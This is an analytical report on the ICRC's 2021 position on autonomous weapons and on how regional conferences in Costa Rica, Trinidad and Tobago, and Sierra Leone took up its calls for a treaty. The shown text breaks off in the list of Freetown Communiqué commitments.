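# The ICRC's recommendations at regional conferences on autonomous weapons, 2023–2024

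## What the ICRC recommends, and why

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Navies have long used such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and armed forces are now developing them for a much wider range of targets and places. In 2023 and 2024, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments at three regional conferences, in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone, to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its recommendations go back to a position it published in Geneva on 12 May 2021.

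The ICRC is a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation. States gave it a mandate, through the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and other treaties, to protect and assist people caught up in armed conflict. It also works on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and protects civilians and fighters who are out of action. Only states can make that law, but the ICRC has often done preparatory work for it. The *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, of March 2024, cites the ICRC's part in the rules on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The ICRC first voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011 and has called for international limits since 2015. Until 2021 it left open whether those limits should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices.

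Under the ICRC's definition, a person launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on. From then on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC (2021) counts some tank-mounted systems that intercept incoming rockets, and notes that mines can also be seen as crude autonomous weapons. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already chosen, and software that advises a commander. But many remote-controlled weapons can already identify and track targets, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would let them fire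 on their own as well.

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts its membership at 128 states. Member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2016. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol, or even the mandate to negotiate one. Supporters of a treaty complain of "continued abuse" of this rule, as in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, and some would rather negotiate elsewhere.

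### The position of 12 May 2021

The ICRC recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules, with this content:

1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons: those designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons: those designed or used to apply force against persons.
3. Regulation of all other autonomous weapons, through a combination of
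   - limits on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military objectives by nature (a radar or a warship, as opposed to a lorry that soldiers have borrowed);
   - limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that a human can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
   - limits on the situations of use, such as allowing these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
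   - requirements for human–machine interaction, notably effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

This combination of bans on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest is called the two-tier approach. It would leave many existing systems legal. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) repeats that the ICRC's aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which refers to the human judgement that must remain over the use of force but has no agreed legal definition. The ICRC regards human control as the principle behind the rules and does not think a treaty needs to list it as a separate requirement.

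### Why ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

The argument starts from an existing rule of customary IHL, which prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Only people have the legal duty to direct a weapon and limit its effects. With an autonomous weapon, they must make the judgements this requires before they activate it, because afterwards it selects and strikes targets without them.

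In its legal paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025), the ICRC says that a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, whoever or whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. A commander who does not know what will trigger a strike cannot do this, and using the weapon is then "tantamount to blind firing". Afterwards, no one can explain why the weapon hit a particular person or building, which makes it harder to hold those responsible to account.

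Up to this point the argument is hard to fault, and much of it restates existing law, but its factual premise about which weapons fail the test is open to dispute. The ICRC accepted in 2021 that the effects of every autonomous weapon are unpredictable to some degree, so the ban needs a threshold. The ICRC's main candidates for the ban are weapons that incorporate machine learning, above all where the software can change what triggers a strike after the attack has begun, and complex swarms that may behave in ways their users did not foresee. A commander using such a swarm could work only from probabilities, and the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that this would be enough. That conclusion needs more support than the ICRC gives it, because gunners also work from probabilities. A swarm would fail the test if its spread of outcomes were unknown, or too wide for the place where it flies, and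 this will differ from one system to the next.

### Why ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons

Here the ICRC has an ethical argument and a legal one, and they fail or succeed separately.

The ethical argument is that a morally responsible decision to kill requires human deliberation. Humans have moral agency and responsibility that weapons and software lack, however sophisticated they are. Deliberation also recognises the dignity of the person under attack and leaves room for restraint, since a soldier may hold fire even when the law would allow the shot. In what the ICRC calls "death by algorithm", an anti-personnel autonomous weapon reduces a person to sensor data that fit a profile, and nobody deliberates about killing that particular person.

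If the ethical argument is sound, it applies even to a machine that never misidentifies anyone. The ICRC concedes, however, that people who share the concern do not always make clear whether it should rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger humans, or only those that target humans directly. The ICRC draws the line at direct targeting, where it considers the concern most acute. But an autonomous weapon that strikes a crewed tank or warship also kills people whom nobody individually chose, and the ICRC's scheme would permit it within limits. Direct targeting is a reasonable place for a treaty to draw the line, though the ethical premises alone do not settle the question.

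The legal argument concerns the risk of attacking protected people by mistake. IHL forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Whether a person has this protection depends on conduct, intention and context, and the ICRC gives several examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base temporarily loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. Some states interpret a white flag as surrender, others only as a wish to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder a rifle and shoot.

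A person's status can also change within seconds. The user of an autonomous weapon assesses status when activating it, without knowing who will trigger the strike, and a generalised profile is unlikely to capture all the signs that someone has become protected. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, especially in swarms or otherwise at scale, may amount to a denial of quarter (fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors), which IHL forbids.

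Unlike the ethical argument, this one depends partly on what sensors and software can do, so better recognition would weaken it. The ICRC doubts that better recognition would be enough, because it thinks nobody can turn these qualitative judgements into numerical values for a target profile. It also cites a precedent, the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, which outlaws mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal.

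### The limits on other weapons, and what has changed since 2021

A predictable weapon that attacks only objects can still go wrong if circumstances change between activation and strike. The restrictions are meant to reduce that risk. A lorry carrying troops to the front is a military objective only while it does so, and an hour later an identical lorry may be full of fleeing civilians. A military radar's status does not change in this way. Shorter missions over smaller areas make unexpected changes less likely, and a supervisor who can switch the weapon off can respond to those that occur. The ICRC took these limits from military practice, in which armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under human supervision.

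The structure of the ICRC's position and the substance of its two proposed bans have not changed since 2021, but the restrictions have become firmer. In 2021 the ICRC introduced its limits on targets and situations with "such as", offering them as examples of what states might agree. By October 2025 it had dropped "such as" and wanted new rules to confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and to situations without civilians or civilian objects. The treaty language it offered the UN in March 2024 was already strict on targets, but on location it asked states only to avoid "concentrations of civilians". The ICRC also now asks for a cap on the number of engagements, and for a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where a human cannot supervise the weapon and intervene. The March 2026 edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian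 Law* keeps the recommendations of the October text and adds an executive summary and editorial updates.

### An illustration

Four hypothetical weapons show how the scheme sorts cases. The first is a munition that circles over an empty stretch of desert and dives at enemy military radars. Its user knows what triggers it, a radar of this kind is a military objective by nature, and no civilians are near. The ICRC's rules would allow it if it flies for a limited time over a limited area, makes a limited number of strikes, and its operator can call it off.

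If the same munition is used over a town, it still does not target people, but the limit on situations of use rules it out because civilians are present. Here the ICRC asks for more than existing law clearly requires. Under the general rules, an attack on a radar in a town can be lawful if the user can assess the possible strikes in advance, takes feasible precautions, and does not expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the user does not know whether a civilian airport's radar would also trigger the munition, the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons applies as well.

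The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover a drone that attacks anyone who matches a sensor profile, wherever it flies. The ban would apply even on a front line that all civilians have left, since soldiers there may be wounded or trying to surrender.

The last case is a system that keeps learning after deployment. If the learning can change what triggers a strike in ways its user cannot foresee, the system is an unpredictable autonomous weapon, even if its makers intended it only for radars. If it only learns to fly more efficiently, without any change to its targets or effects, the ban does not cover it. It is harder to classify a weapon whose developers trained it by machine learning and then froze the software. That depends on whether its user can really understand and predict what it will do, and the ICRC is sceptical.

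### Objections and replies

The ICRC argues that existing law is not enough because states disagree about what it requires of autonomous weapons, and because it does not answer every ethical question. The ICRC accepts that IHL applies to these weapons and already prohibits some of them. It also accepts that legal reviews, which states party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I must carry out on new weapons, should lead to many of the limits it wants. Some governments hold that existing law is enough. Russia, for example, argued in a 2019 working paper for the CCW expert group that faithful application of existing law would meet the concerns.

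The point about disagreement is the stronger of the two, because a rule that each army reads differently gives little guidance to a developer or a commander. But there is some tension in the ICRC's case, because it presents its limits both as grounded in existing law and as going beyond it. A state may see no need for a treaty if it thinks existing law already supports the limits, and may not want to be bound if it thinks they go further. The ICRC can fairly answer that some parts of its package rest on existing law and others add to it.

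Another objection is that autonomous weapons may be more precise and so spare civilians. The United States made this case to the same expert group in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology, and the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a summary of governments' submissions, covers "potential benefits" alongside the concerns. The ICRC answers that autonomy reduces precision, because the user knows less about the target and about when and where it will be struck. It also argues for comparing humans who use other weapons against targets they choose with humans who use autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically choose, instead of the usual comparison between humans and machines. Armies would still be free to put better sensors and guidance into weapons for which a person selects the target.

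This reply is convincing against the claim that precision requires autonomy, but less convincing as a claim about results. The ICRC uses "precision" to mean knowing the target in advance, whereas proponents may mean hitting the right thing more often, and the ICRC offers no measurements of that. In June 2026 the ICRC added that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about promises made for new weapons in general, but it does not isolate the effect of autonomous ones.

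The word "unpredictable" may also be too vague to define what is banned. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that it still had to work out with states exactly what the bans would cover. Its fullest answer is the treaty language of March 2024, which replaces the adjective with a two-part test. The user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it to apply force. The user must also be able to predict and limit its effects as IHL requires. The test requires only a "reasonable degree of certainty".

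Engineers already work with requirements of this kind. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars strictly require predictability and reliability. The word "reasonable" is still open to argument, but so is "excessive" in the ban on excessive civilian harm, which armed forces have to apply in every attack. The vagueness is a weak argument against a ban, though it does mean that the test needs careful drafting and an agreed way to check it.

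## Belén and Port of Spain, 2023: Latin America and the Caribbean

By early 2023, governments had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for nine years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Costa Rica tried a regional approach. On 23 and 24 February, its government and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation, held a conference in Belén, near the capital, San José, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, describes it as the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. Nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean sent representatives.

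Thirteen countries from outside the region came as observers, including Russia and the United States, which had resisted treaty negotiations in Geneva. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC, both spoke in favour of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 200 non-governmental organisations, also had a strong presence.

### What the ICRC asked for in Belén

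In her *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (2023), Spoljaric Egger summarized in two sentences the ICRC's 2021 position, which calls for two bans and strict constraints on all other autonomous weapons. She did not say what the constraints should be, and spent more of her speech on why these particular governments should act.

She reminded the delegates that many of their states had played an essential part in the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. These states had also helped to protect the 2008 ban on cluster munitions when some CCW members wanted a weaker protocol that would have let states keep part of their stocks. She asked the delegates to agree "a strong regional commitment" to negotiate and adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons.

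None of these three treaties was adopted through a process that gave every state a veto, though Spoljaric Egger did not mention this. The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. It also gave the mandate to negotiate the nuclear ban, while a group of like-minded states wrote the cluster munitions convention outside the UN. Spoljaric Egger named no forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but delegates could easily infer that it need not be one that requires consensus. The drawback of this method is that important states may not join. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and Russia and the United States remain outside the cluster munitions convention.

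Docherty's talk at the conference, *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), presented a slightly different version of the two bans, concentrating on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. She and the ICRC agree about the first ban, but for the second, the ICRC asks whether the user can understand and predict the weapon, while Docherty asks whether a human controls it. The two tests will often give the same result, but a fully predictable weapon that cannot be called back could pass the ICRC's test and fail Docherty's.

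### The Belén Communiqué

The conference ended with a joint text, the Belén Communiqué. The states' central commitment was to work together to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a treaty that would both prohibit and regulate autonomy in weapons systems. This gave the ICRC nearly everything it had asked for on whether there should be a treaty, although the states committed only to promoting a negotiation, not to negotiating and adopting a treaty.

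The ICRC got less of what it wanted on the treaty's contents. The commitment to prohibitions and regulations follows the outline of the two-tier approach, but it names neither of the ICRC's proposed bans. A government could support the commitment and still want anti-personnel autonomous weapons to remain legal. In Just Security, Docherty and Wareham attribute their list of weapons a treaty should ban to their campaign, the ICRC and many states, not to the communiqué. Leaving the bans out probably made it easier for so many governments to agree within two days.

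The communiqué relies instead on meaningful human control. The states called it "paramount" to maintain this control, both to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure that individuals and states are held accountable for their actions. This is compatible with the ICRC's view that human control is the principle behind the rules. But because the term is undefined, negotiators have only a purpose and must still work out the rules.

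The states also invoked the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Wareham (2025) explains in *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that where no specific law covers a matter, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants. She holds that the clause legally obliges states to take ethical concerns into account.

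Lawyers disagree about how far the Martens Clause reaches. On a modest reading, it means that an act is not permissible merely because no treaty rule forbids it. On a stronger one, a weapon can be unlawful because it offends the public conscience. The communiqué does not need the stronger reading, since its preamble calls for developing and strengthening the law. The clause is useful for that purpose because it is already part of IHL, so a government can raise a moral objection, such as the ICRC's objection to machines killing people nobody chose as targets, without going outside the law of war.

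The communiqué mentions the CCW and "other multilateral fora" as possible venues for negotiation. Other venues mattered to the Caribbean because several of its states had not joined the CCW. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed possible action in various venues, notably the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums", which goes further than what the states had agreed, since they kept the CCW as an option and chose no venue. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty, is more careful. It says the communiqué helps make political work outside the CCW normal, but concedes that the communiqué sets no specific roadmap.

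### How many states adopted it

The ICRC alone has given three figures for the number of States. It referred to "more than thirty States" in March 2023 (ICRC, 2023) and counted 32 in a later statement. Its president said 33 in a speech reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. Press reports, such as The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023), also mostly give 33.

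The figure of 33 is questionable because it would include every independent state in Latin America and the Caribbean. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) uses it but lists only 29 states from the region as participants, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Those four may have supported the text without attending, but Docherty and Wareham write in Just Security that "nearly every" country in the region endorsed it, which suggests that not all did. "More than 30" is the safest figure because it is compatible with every published total.

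### The American and Dutch alternatives

On 16 February, a week before the Belén conference, the United States proposed a political declaration of non-binding guidelines on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The same day, the Netherlands issued a "call to action" at the end of a conference it co-hosted with South Korea in The Hague, and soon listed 57 countries as supporters. The call to action warns that armed forces may suffer if they adopt AI too early or too late. Neither government called for new international law in its text.

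Stop Killer Robots (2023) called the American commitments "among the weakest" that any state had proposed in UN discussions. This is a reasonable judgement of their legal force, but the American and Belén texts have different purposes. The American guidelines concern how armed forces should use all kinds of military AI now, under existing law. The Belén states promised to work for a treaty on one kind of weapon. Such a treaty would take years and might never bind the countries that build most of these weapons.

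Within days of the communiqué, the US State Department (2023) said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. The department was responding to Breaking Defense, a news site, which had asked whether the communiqué's call for urgent negotiations was helpful or counterproductive.

### Endorsements in the Americas

On 25 March, the heads of state and government of the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries met in Santo Domingo and echoed the Belén communiqué in somewhat weaker terms. The Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) repeats parts of it almost word for word and commits the leaders to promoting the negotiation of a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. It drops the word "urgent" and, like the communiqué, names neither of the bans the ICRC recommended. But the summit raised the commitment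 from delegates to national leaders and extended it to Spain and Portugal, both members of NATO.

The General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS), which includes the United States, addressed autonomous weapons in a resolution of 22 June 2023 on international law, published in *Declarations and Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly* (2024). Member states emphasised the need for meaningful human control and took note of the Belén conference and its communiqué, but did not call for a treaty. They encouraged one another to contribute to discussions and asked two OAS committees to hold a joint meeting on how these weapons could comply with international law.

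The United States did not accept even this wording, and recorded in a footnote that it did not support that part of the OAS resolution. It objected that meaningful human control is not a requirement of existing IHL and that the CCW expert group had found no consensus on the term. The resolution also calls the expert group "an appropriate forum" for debate, while the United States insisted that it was "the appropriate multilateral forum". The resolution is often listed as support for Belén, but it is better evidence of how far the region could go when the United States took part.

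Sophie Orr, the ICRC's regional director for the Americas, also cited two Central American texts in *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2023), her speech in Port of Spain that September. One was a communiqué of the Central American Integration System (SICA), an organisation of governments, and the other was a resolution of the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN). She presented these and the Belén and OAS texts as signs of the region's "commitment and leadership". That is a fair description of political interest, but her list does not distinguish states that had asked for a treaty from an assembly that had asked only for a meeting.

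### What the ICRC added in Port of Spain

Orr was speaking at a conference of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), an organisation of Caribbean states, on 5 and 6 September 2023. CARICOM's Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS) hosted it with the Office of the Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago, the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that is a member of the campaign. Government representatives attended, as did officials from bodies such as the Caribbean Court of Justice and the Regional Security System. The opening speakers included Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, Maritza Chan Valverde.

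Orr repeated much of what Spoljaric Egger had said in Belén, in places word for word, and asked for "a strong regional declaration". But she was more specific, warning that a software update could make many of today's remote-controlled weapons autonomous. This matters in practice for small states, because a government that buys or confiscates a remote-controlled drone may not be able to tell from the outside whether it can also select and attack targets by itself.

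Orr also appealed to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, which she said every CARICOM member state had ratified. The treaty grew out of the harm done by weapons whose effects nobody could adequately control. The comparison suits the ICRC's purposes, but governments banned mines after decades of recorded deaths and injuries, whereas much of the case against autonomous weapons concerns harm that has not yet occurred. Orr acknowledged this difference when she explained that the ICRC judges weapons by their actual effects or, for weapons not yet deployed, by their foreseeable ones.

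Unlike Spoljaric Egger, she also specified the "strict constraints" on other autonomous weapons. She went through the limits on the ICRC's 2021 list and presented them as examples, as the ICRC had in 2021. The targets she had in mind were clearly defined military objects such as missiles, tanks and military aircraft.

### The CARICOM Declaration

On 6 September, the CARICOM states adopted a declaration that is much closer to the ICRC's recommendations than the Belén Communiqué is. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) gives the main wording, which commits the states to work towards negotiating a treaty with both of the bans the ICRC recommends.

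| | ICRC | CARICOM Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Ban based on how the weapon works | Autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain | "unpredictable or uncontrollable AWS capable of using force without meaningful human control" |
| Ban based on the target | Autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons | Those "designed or employed to apply force against persons" |
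| Other autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use, with human supervision | "regulations for other forms of AWS" |

The ICRC's and CARICOM's wording on weapons that target people is practically identical. CARICOM widened the ban on unpredictable weapons by adding "or uncontrollable". This could ban a munition that does exactly what its designers intended but that nobody can recall after launch. The ICRC would regulate such a weapon, for instance by requiring a self-destruction mechanism.

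The rest of the phrase, "capable of using force without meaningful human control", is harder to interpret. It may describe the weapons in question, or it may add a condition that a weapon must meet before the ban applies. Negotiators would have to settle this and also define meaningful human control, a definition that the ICRC's version of the ban does not require. The commitment covers other autonomous weapons only briefly and contains none of the limits that Orr had listed that day or the day before.

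Others besides the ICRC contributed to this result. Stop Killer Robots co-organised the conference and had sought similar bans for years. The states agreed the text after a series of consultations, so they may have settled much of it before Orr spoke. The ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons seems to combine the ICRC's test of predictability with the campaign's test of human control. The declaration also warns of "digital dehumanisation", a term the campaign often uses for reducing people to data that machines then act on.

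### Gangs, borders and discrimination

Other parts of the declaration reflect the Caribbean's security problems. The states wanted a treaty to take account of the risk that autonomous weapons will reach armed groups, terrorists and criminals. CARICOM (2023) criticises international discussions for concentrating on wars and IHL, and mentions gangs among the possible users. The region's experience with guns gives grounds for this concern. At its June session, the Organization of American States had recognised the "severe implications" of illicit firearms trafficking for the security and development of small Caribbean states.

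The ICRC's main legal argument rests on IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. Most gang violence and police work is instead governed by human rights law and domestic criminal law. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still help keep them from gangs, since weapons that no state makes or buys are harder to steal. But a treaty does not bind gangs directly. To prevent diversion, states would also need export controls, secure stockpiles and criminal penalties, which the declaration's treaty commitment does not address.

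The declaration also refers to the challenges that autonomous weapons pose "to internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security". This seems to mean that criminals might use the weapons against police and border guards. Campaigners tend to worry instead about use by the authorities. Amnesty International, for example, had warned in February about growing autonomy in police equipment. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that applied in peacetime would cover both uses.

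The states called for an "intersectional approach" to discrimination, one that considers how race, class, gender, age and other characteristics combine to put some people at greater risk. The worry is that a system that identifies people from sensor data may make more mistakes about some groups than others. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would largely remove this problem, but the problem would remain wherever states allowed such weapons. It also applies to surveillance and targeting software, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

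### The General Assembly and the declaration's status

The CARICOM states encouraged work on autonomous weapons "within the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums", a clearer preference for a forum than anything in the Belén commitment. Every UN member has a vote in the Assembly, including the Caribbean states outside the CCW, and no single state can veto its resolutions. CARICOM is also used to acting there as a group. In *First Committee General Debate*, delivered on 2 October 2023, Jamaica's ambassador Wallace (2023) spoke for 14 CARICOM members on all the disarmament items before the Assembly.

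The region still supported the CCW. Caribbean Times' *CARIBBEAN-Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* describes a CARICOM workshop in Port of Spain on bringing more countries into the convention, where Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, told governments not to delay their preparations. Costa Rica announced at the UN that it would present a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, in line with what the states had agreed in Belén.

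Like the Belén Communiqué, the CARICOM Declaration is a political text and does not legally bind the governments that adopted it. CARICOM calls it a significant step in advancing the region's position and expects it to inform a future treaty. Each government would have to make any domestic rules itself. InDepthNews' *Caribbean moving against killer robots* (2023) reports that Armour intended to recommend legislation to Trinidad and Tobago's cabinet and, if it agreed, to have the Law Reform Commission develop the policy first.

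## Freetown, April 2024: West Africa

On 5 October 2023, a month after the Port of Spain conference, the ICRC's president and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked world leaders to open negotiations on a treaty and conclude them by 2026. Guterres had already proposed the 2026 deadline in July, in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*.

The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* follows the ICRC's position in outline, but its wording is looser. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and for limits on the rest much like those on the ICRC's list. It describes the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross" and says international law should prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement. Read literally, this prohibition would also cover a weapon that attacks crewed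 tanks, which the ICRC would allow within limits. The call also describes machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself", which is an overstatement because developers can stop a system from learning before deployment.

On 22 December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia), with 11 abstentions. Sierra Leone, Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago co-sponsored the resolution, and its preamble acknowledges the conferences held in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago.

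In the resolution, the United Nations stressed the urgent need to address concerns about these weapons, "in particular" through the CCW expert group, and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, the ICRC and others. It did not call for a treaty, so the United States could vote for the resolution while still holding that it was too early to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the countries that had voted in favour to promote treaty negotiations, but their votes did not commit them to do so. Russia still objected, arguing that the draft sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

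### Who met in Freetown

On 17 and 18 April 2024, Sierra Leone's foreign ministry and the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a civil society organisation, held a conference of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which then had 15 members, in Freetown. It was the first regional meeting on autonomous weapons in Africa. The organisers expected more than 100 delegates, according to the Permanent Mission of Sierra Leone in Geneva's *President Bio Hosts ECOWAS Conference* (2024).

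Sierra Leone's ambassador, Lansana Gberie, helped prepare for the conference by briefing his ECOWAS colleagues in Geneva about two weeks beforehand. Costa Rica's ambassador told them about the Belén conference. In *Sierra Leone Embassy In Switzerland Hosts Ambassadors In Prep For Regional Conference* (2024), the mission announced that the Freetown conference would adopt a "strong outcome document" by consensus, so any government with doubts could hold out for weaker wording.

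The final communiqué was issued in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" and does not list the countries. Conteh (2024), in *ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region*, mentions the foreign ministers of Sierra Leone and The Gambia among the opening speakers. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced in January that they would leave ECOWAS. As Human Rights Watch noted, their withdrawal would take effect only in early 2025, so they were still members in April. It is unclear whether any of them attended.

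It is safer to treat the communiqué as the position of the governments that attended than as that of all 15 ECOWAS members. In the December vote on resolution 78/241, eight members voted in favour, Niger abstained and Mali voted against. The other five did not vote, among them Sierra Leone, which is very unlikely to have objected to a text it had co-sponsored. If the communiqué represented all 15 members, Mali would have gone in four months from opposing a request for a report to supporting a treaty.

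### The arguments for a treaty

In *Keynote Address*, Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio (2024), argued mainly from regional security. He was alarmed that autonomous weapons are so easy to copy and transfer, and feared that insurgents, terrorists and criminals would use them against governments and "already fragile societies". He also warned of an arms race between states and asked who would be accountable for the weapons' actions. He wanted West Africans to help shape the global rules rather than merely receive them, though he did not oppose new technology. He mentioned the ICRC once, when he said that a regional position would help realise the call made by it and other organisations.

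Bio's main argument was about who might obtain the weapons, whereas the ICRC is concerned about what even a disciplined army cannot control after activating them. Insurgents can already do great harm with remote-controlled drones, and autonomous drones would make matters worse because they need no skilled pilot and no radio link that an army could jam. But this fear of proliferation supports export controls at least as well as it supports the ICRC's two bans.

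According to allAfrica, Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, said that weapons similar to autonomous ones were already attacking from the air without human control. He wanted West African leaders to introduce regulations to avoid encouraging the use of such weapons in the region.

The ICRC had been more guarded a month earlier in its statement to the CCW expert group, *Future generations must be protected* (2024). It noted that several companies claim their armed drones can strike autonomously, and some say the drones have already done so in current conflicts. The ICRC found these claims extremely difficult to verify, but judged that the necessary infrastructure exists. This supports Musah's sense of urgency but does not confirm his claim.

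Gberie, the conference's chief organiser, also raised inequality between states in an interview with Ighobor, in *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa*. He said that autonomous weapons could let highly militarised countries inflict violence with impunity, and that an arms race would draw money away from peacebuilding and development. He also argued that international law makes it possible to determine accountability whether or not a state is party to a treaty, in response to the objection that a treaty would be ineffective if the countries using these weapons did not join.

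That is too strong, because a treaty generally binds only its parties, and its rules bind other states only if they become customary law. Gberie's point about a treaty's moral weight is more defensible. The ban on anti-personnel mines, for instance, has influenced some states that never joined it.

### The ICRC's position in March 2024

The ICRC had told the expert group that it looked forward to "continued engagement" in Freetown. However, no text or report of its presentation there has been found, nor has the name of a speaker or panel. The best guide to its recommendations at the time is its 19 March 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, written in response to resolution 78/241.

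In this submission, the ICRC proposed detailed treaty provisions. Both of its bans would apply in all circumstances and cover developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons. The provisions would define an unpredictable autonomous weapon as one that fails the ICRC's two-part test of functioning and effects. They would define an anti-personnel autonomous weapon as one that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words echo the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 convention.

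For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits similar to those it listed in 2021. It also wanted the treaty to bind every party to a civil war on a member state's territory, including non-state armed groups. This provision matters more in West Africa than in the Caribbean, because fighting between an army and an organised insurgent group often counts as an armed conflict, while most gang violence does not. The ICRC also proposed criminal penalties. Even if insurgents ignored the treaty, these penalties and the ban on transfers would give governments a legal basis for prosecuting people who supply insurgents with prohibited weapons.

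The ICRC did not want arguments about verification to delay the bans, and pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions. It credited the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly with the groundwork, and left governments to choose where to negotiate.

### The Freetown Communiqué

In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), the representatives made four commitments:

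1. to support the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, "with specific prohibitions and regulations", in accordance with international law and ethical principles;
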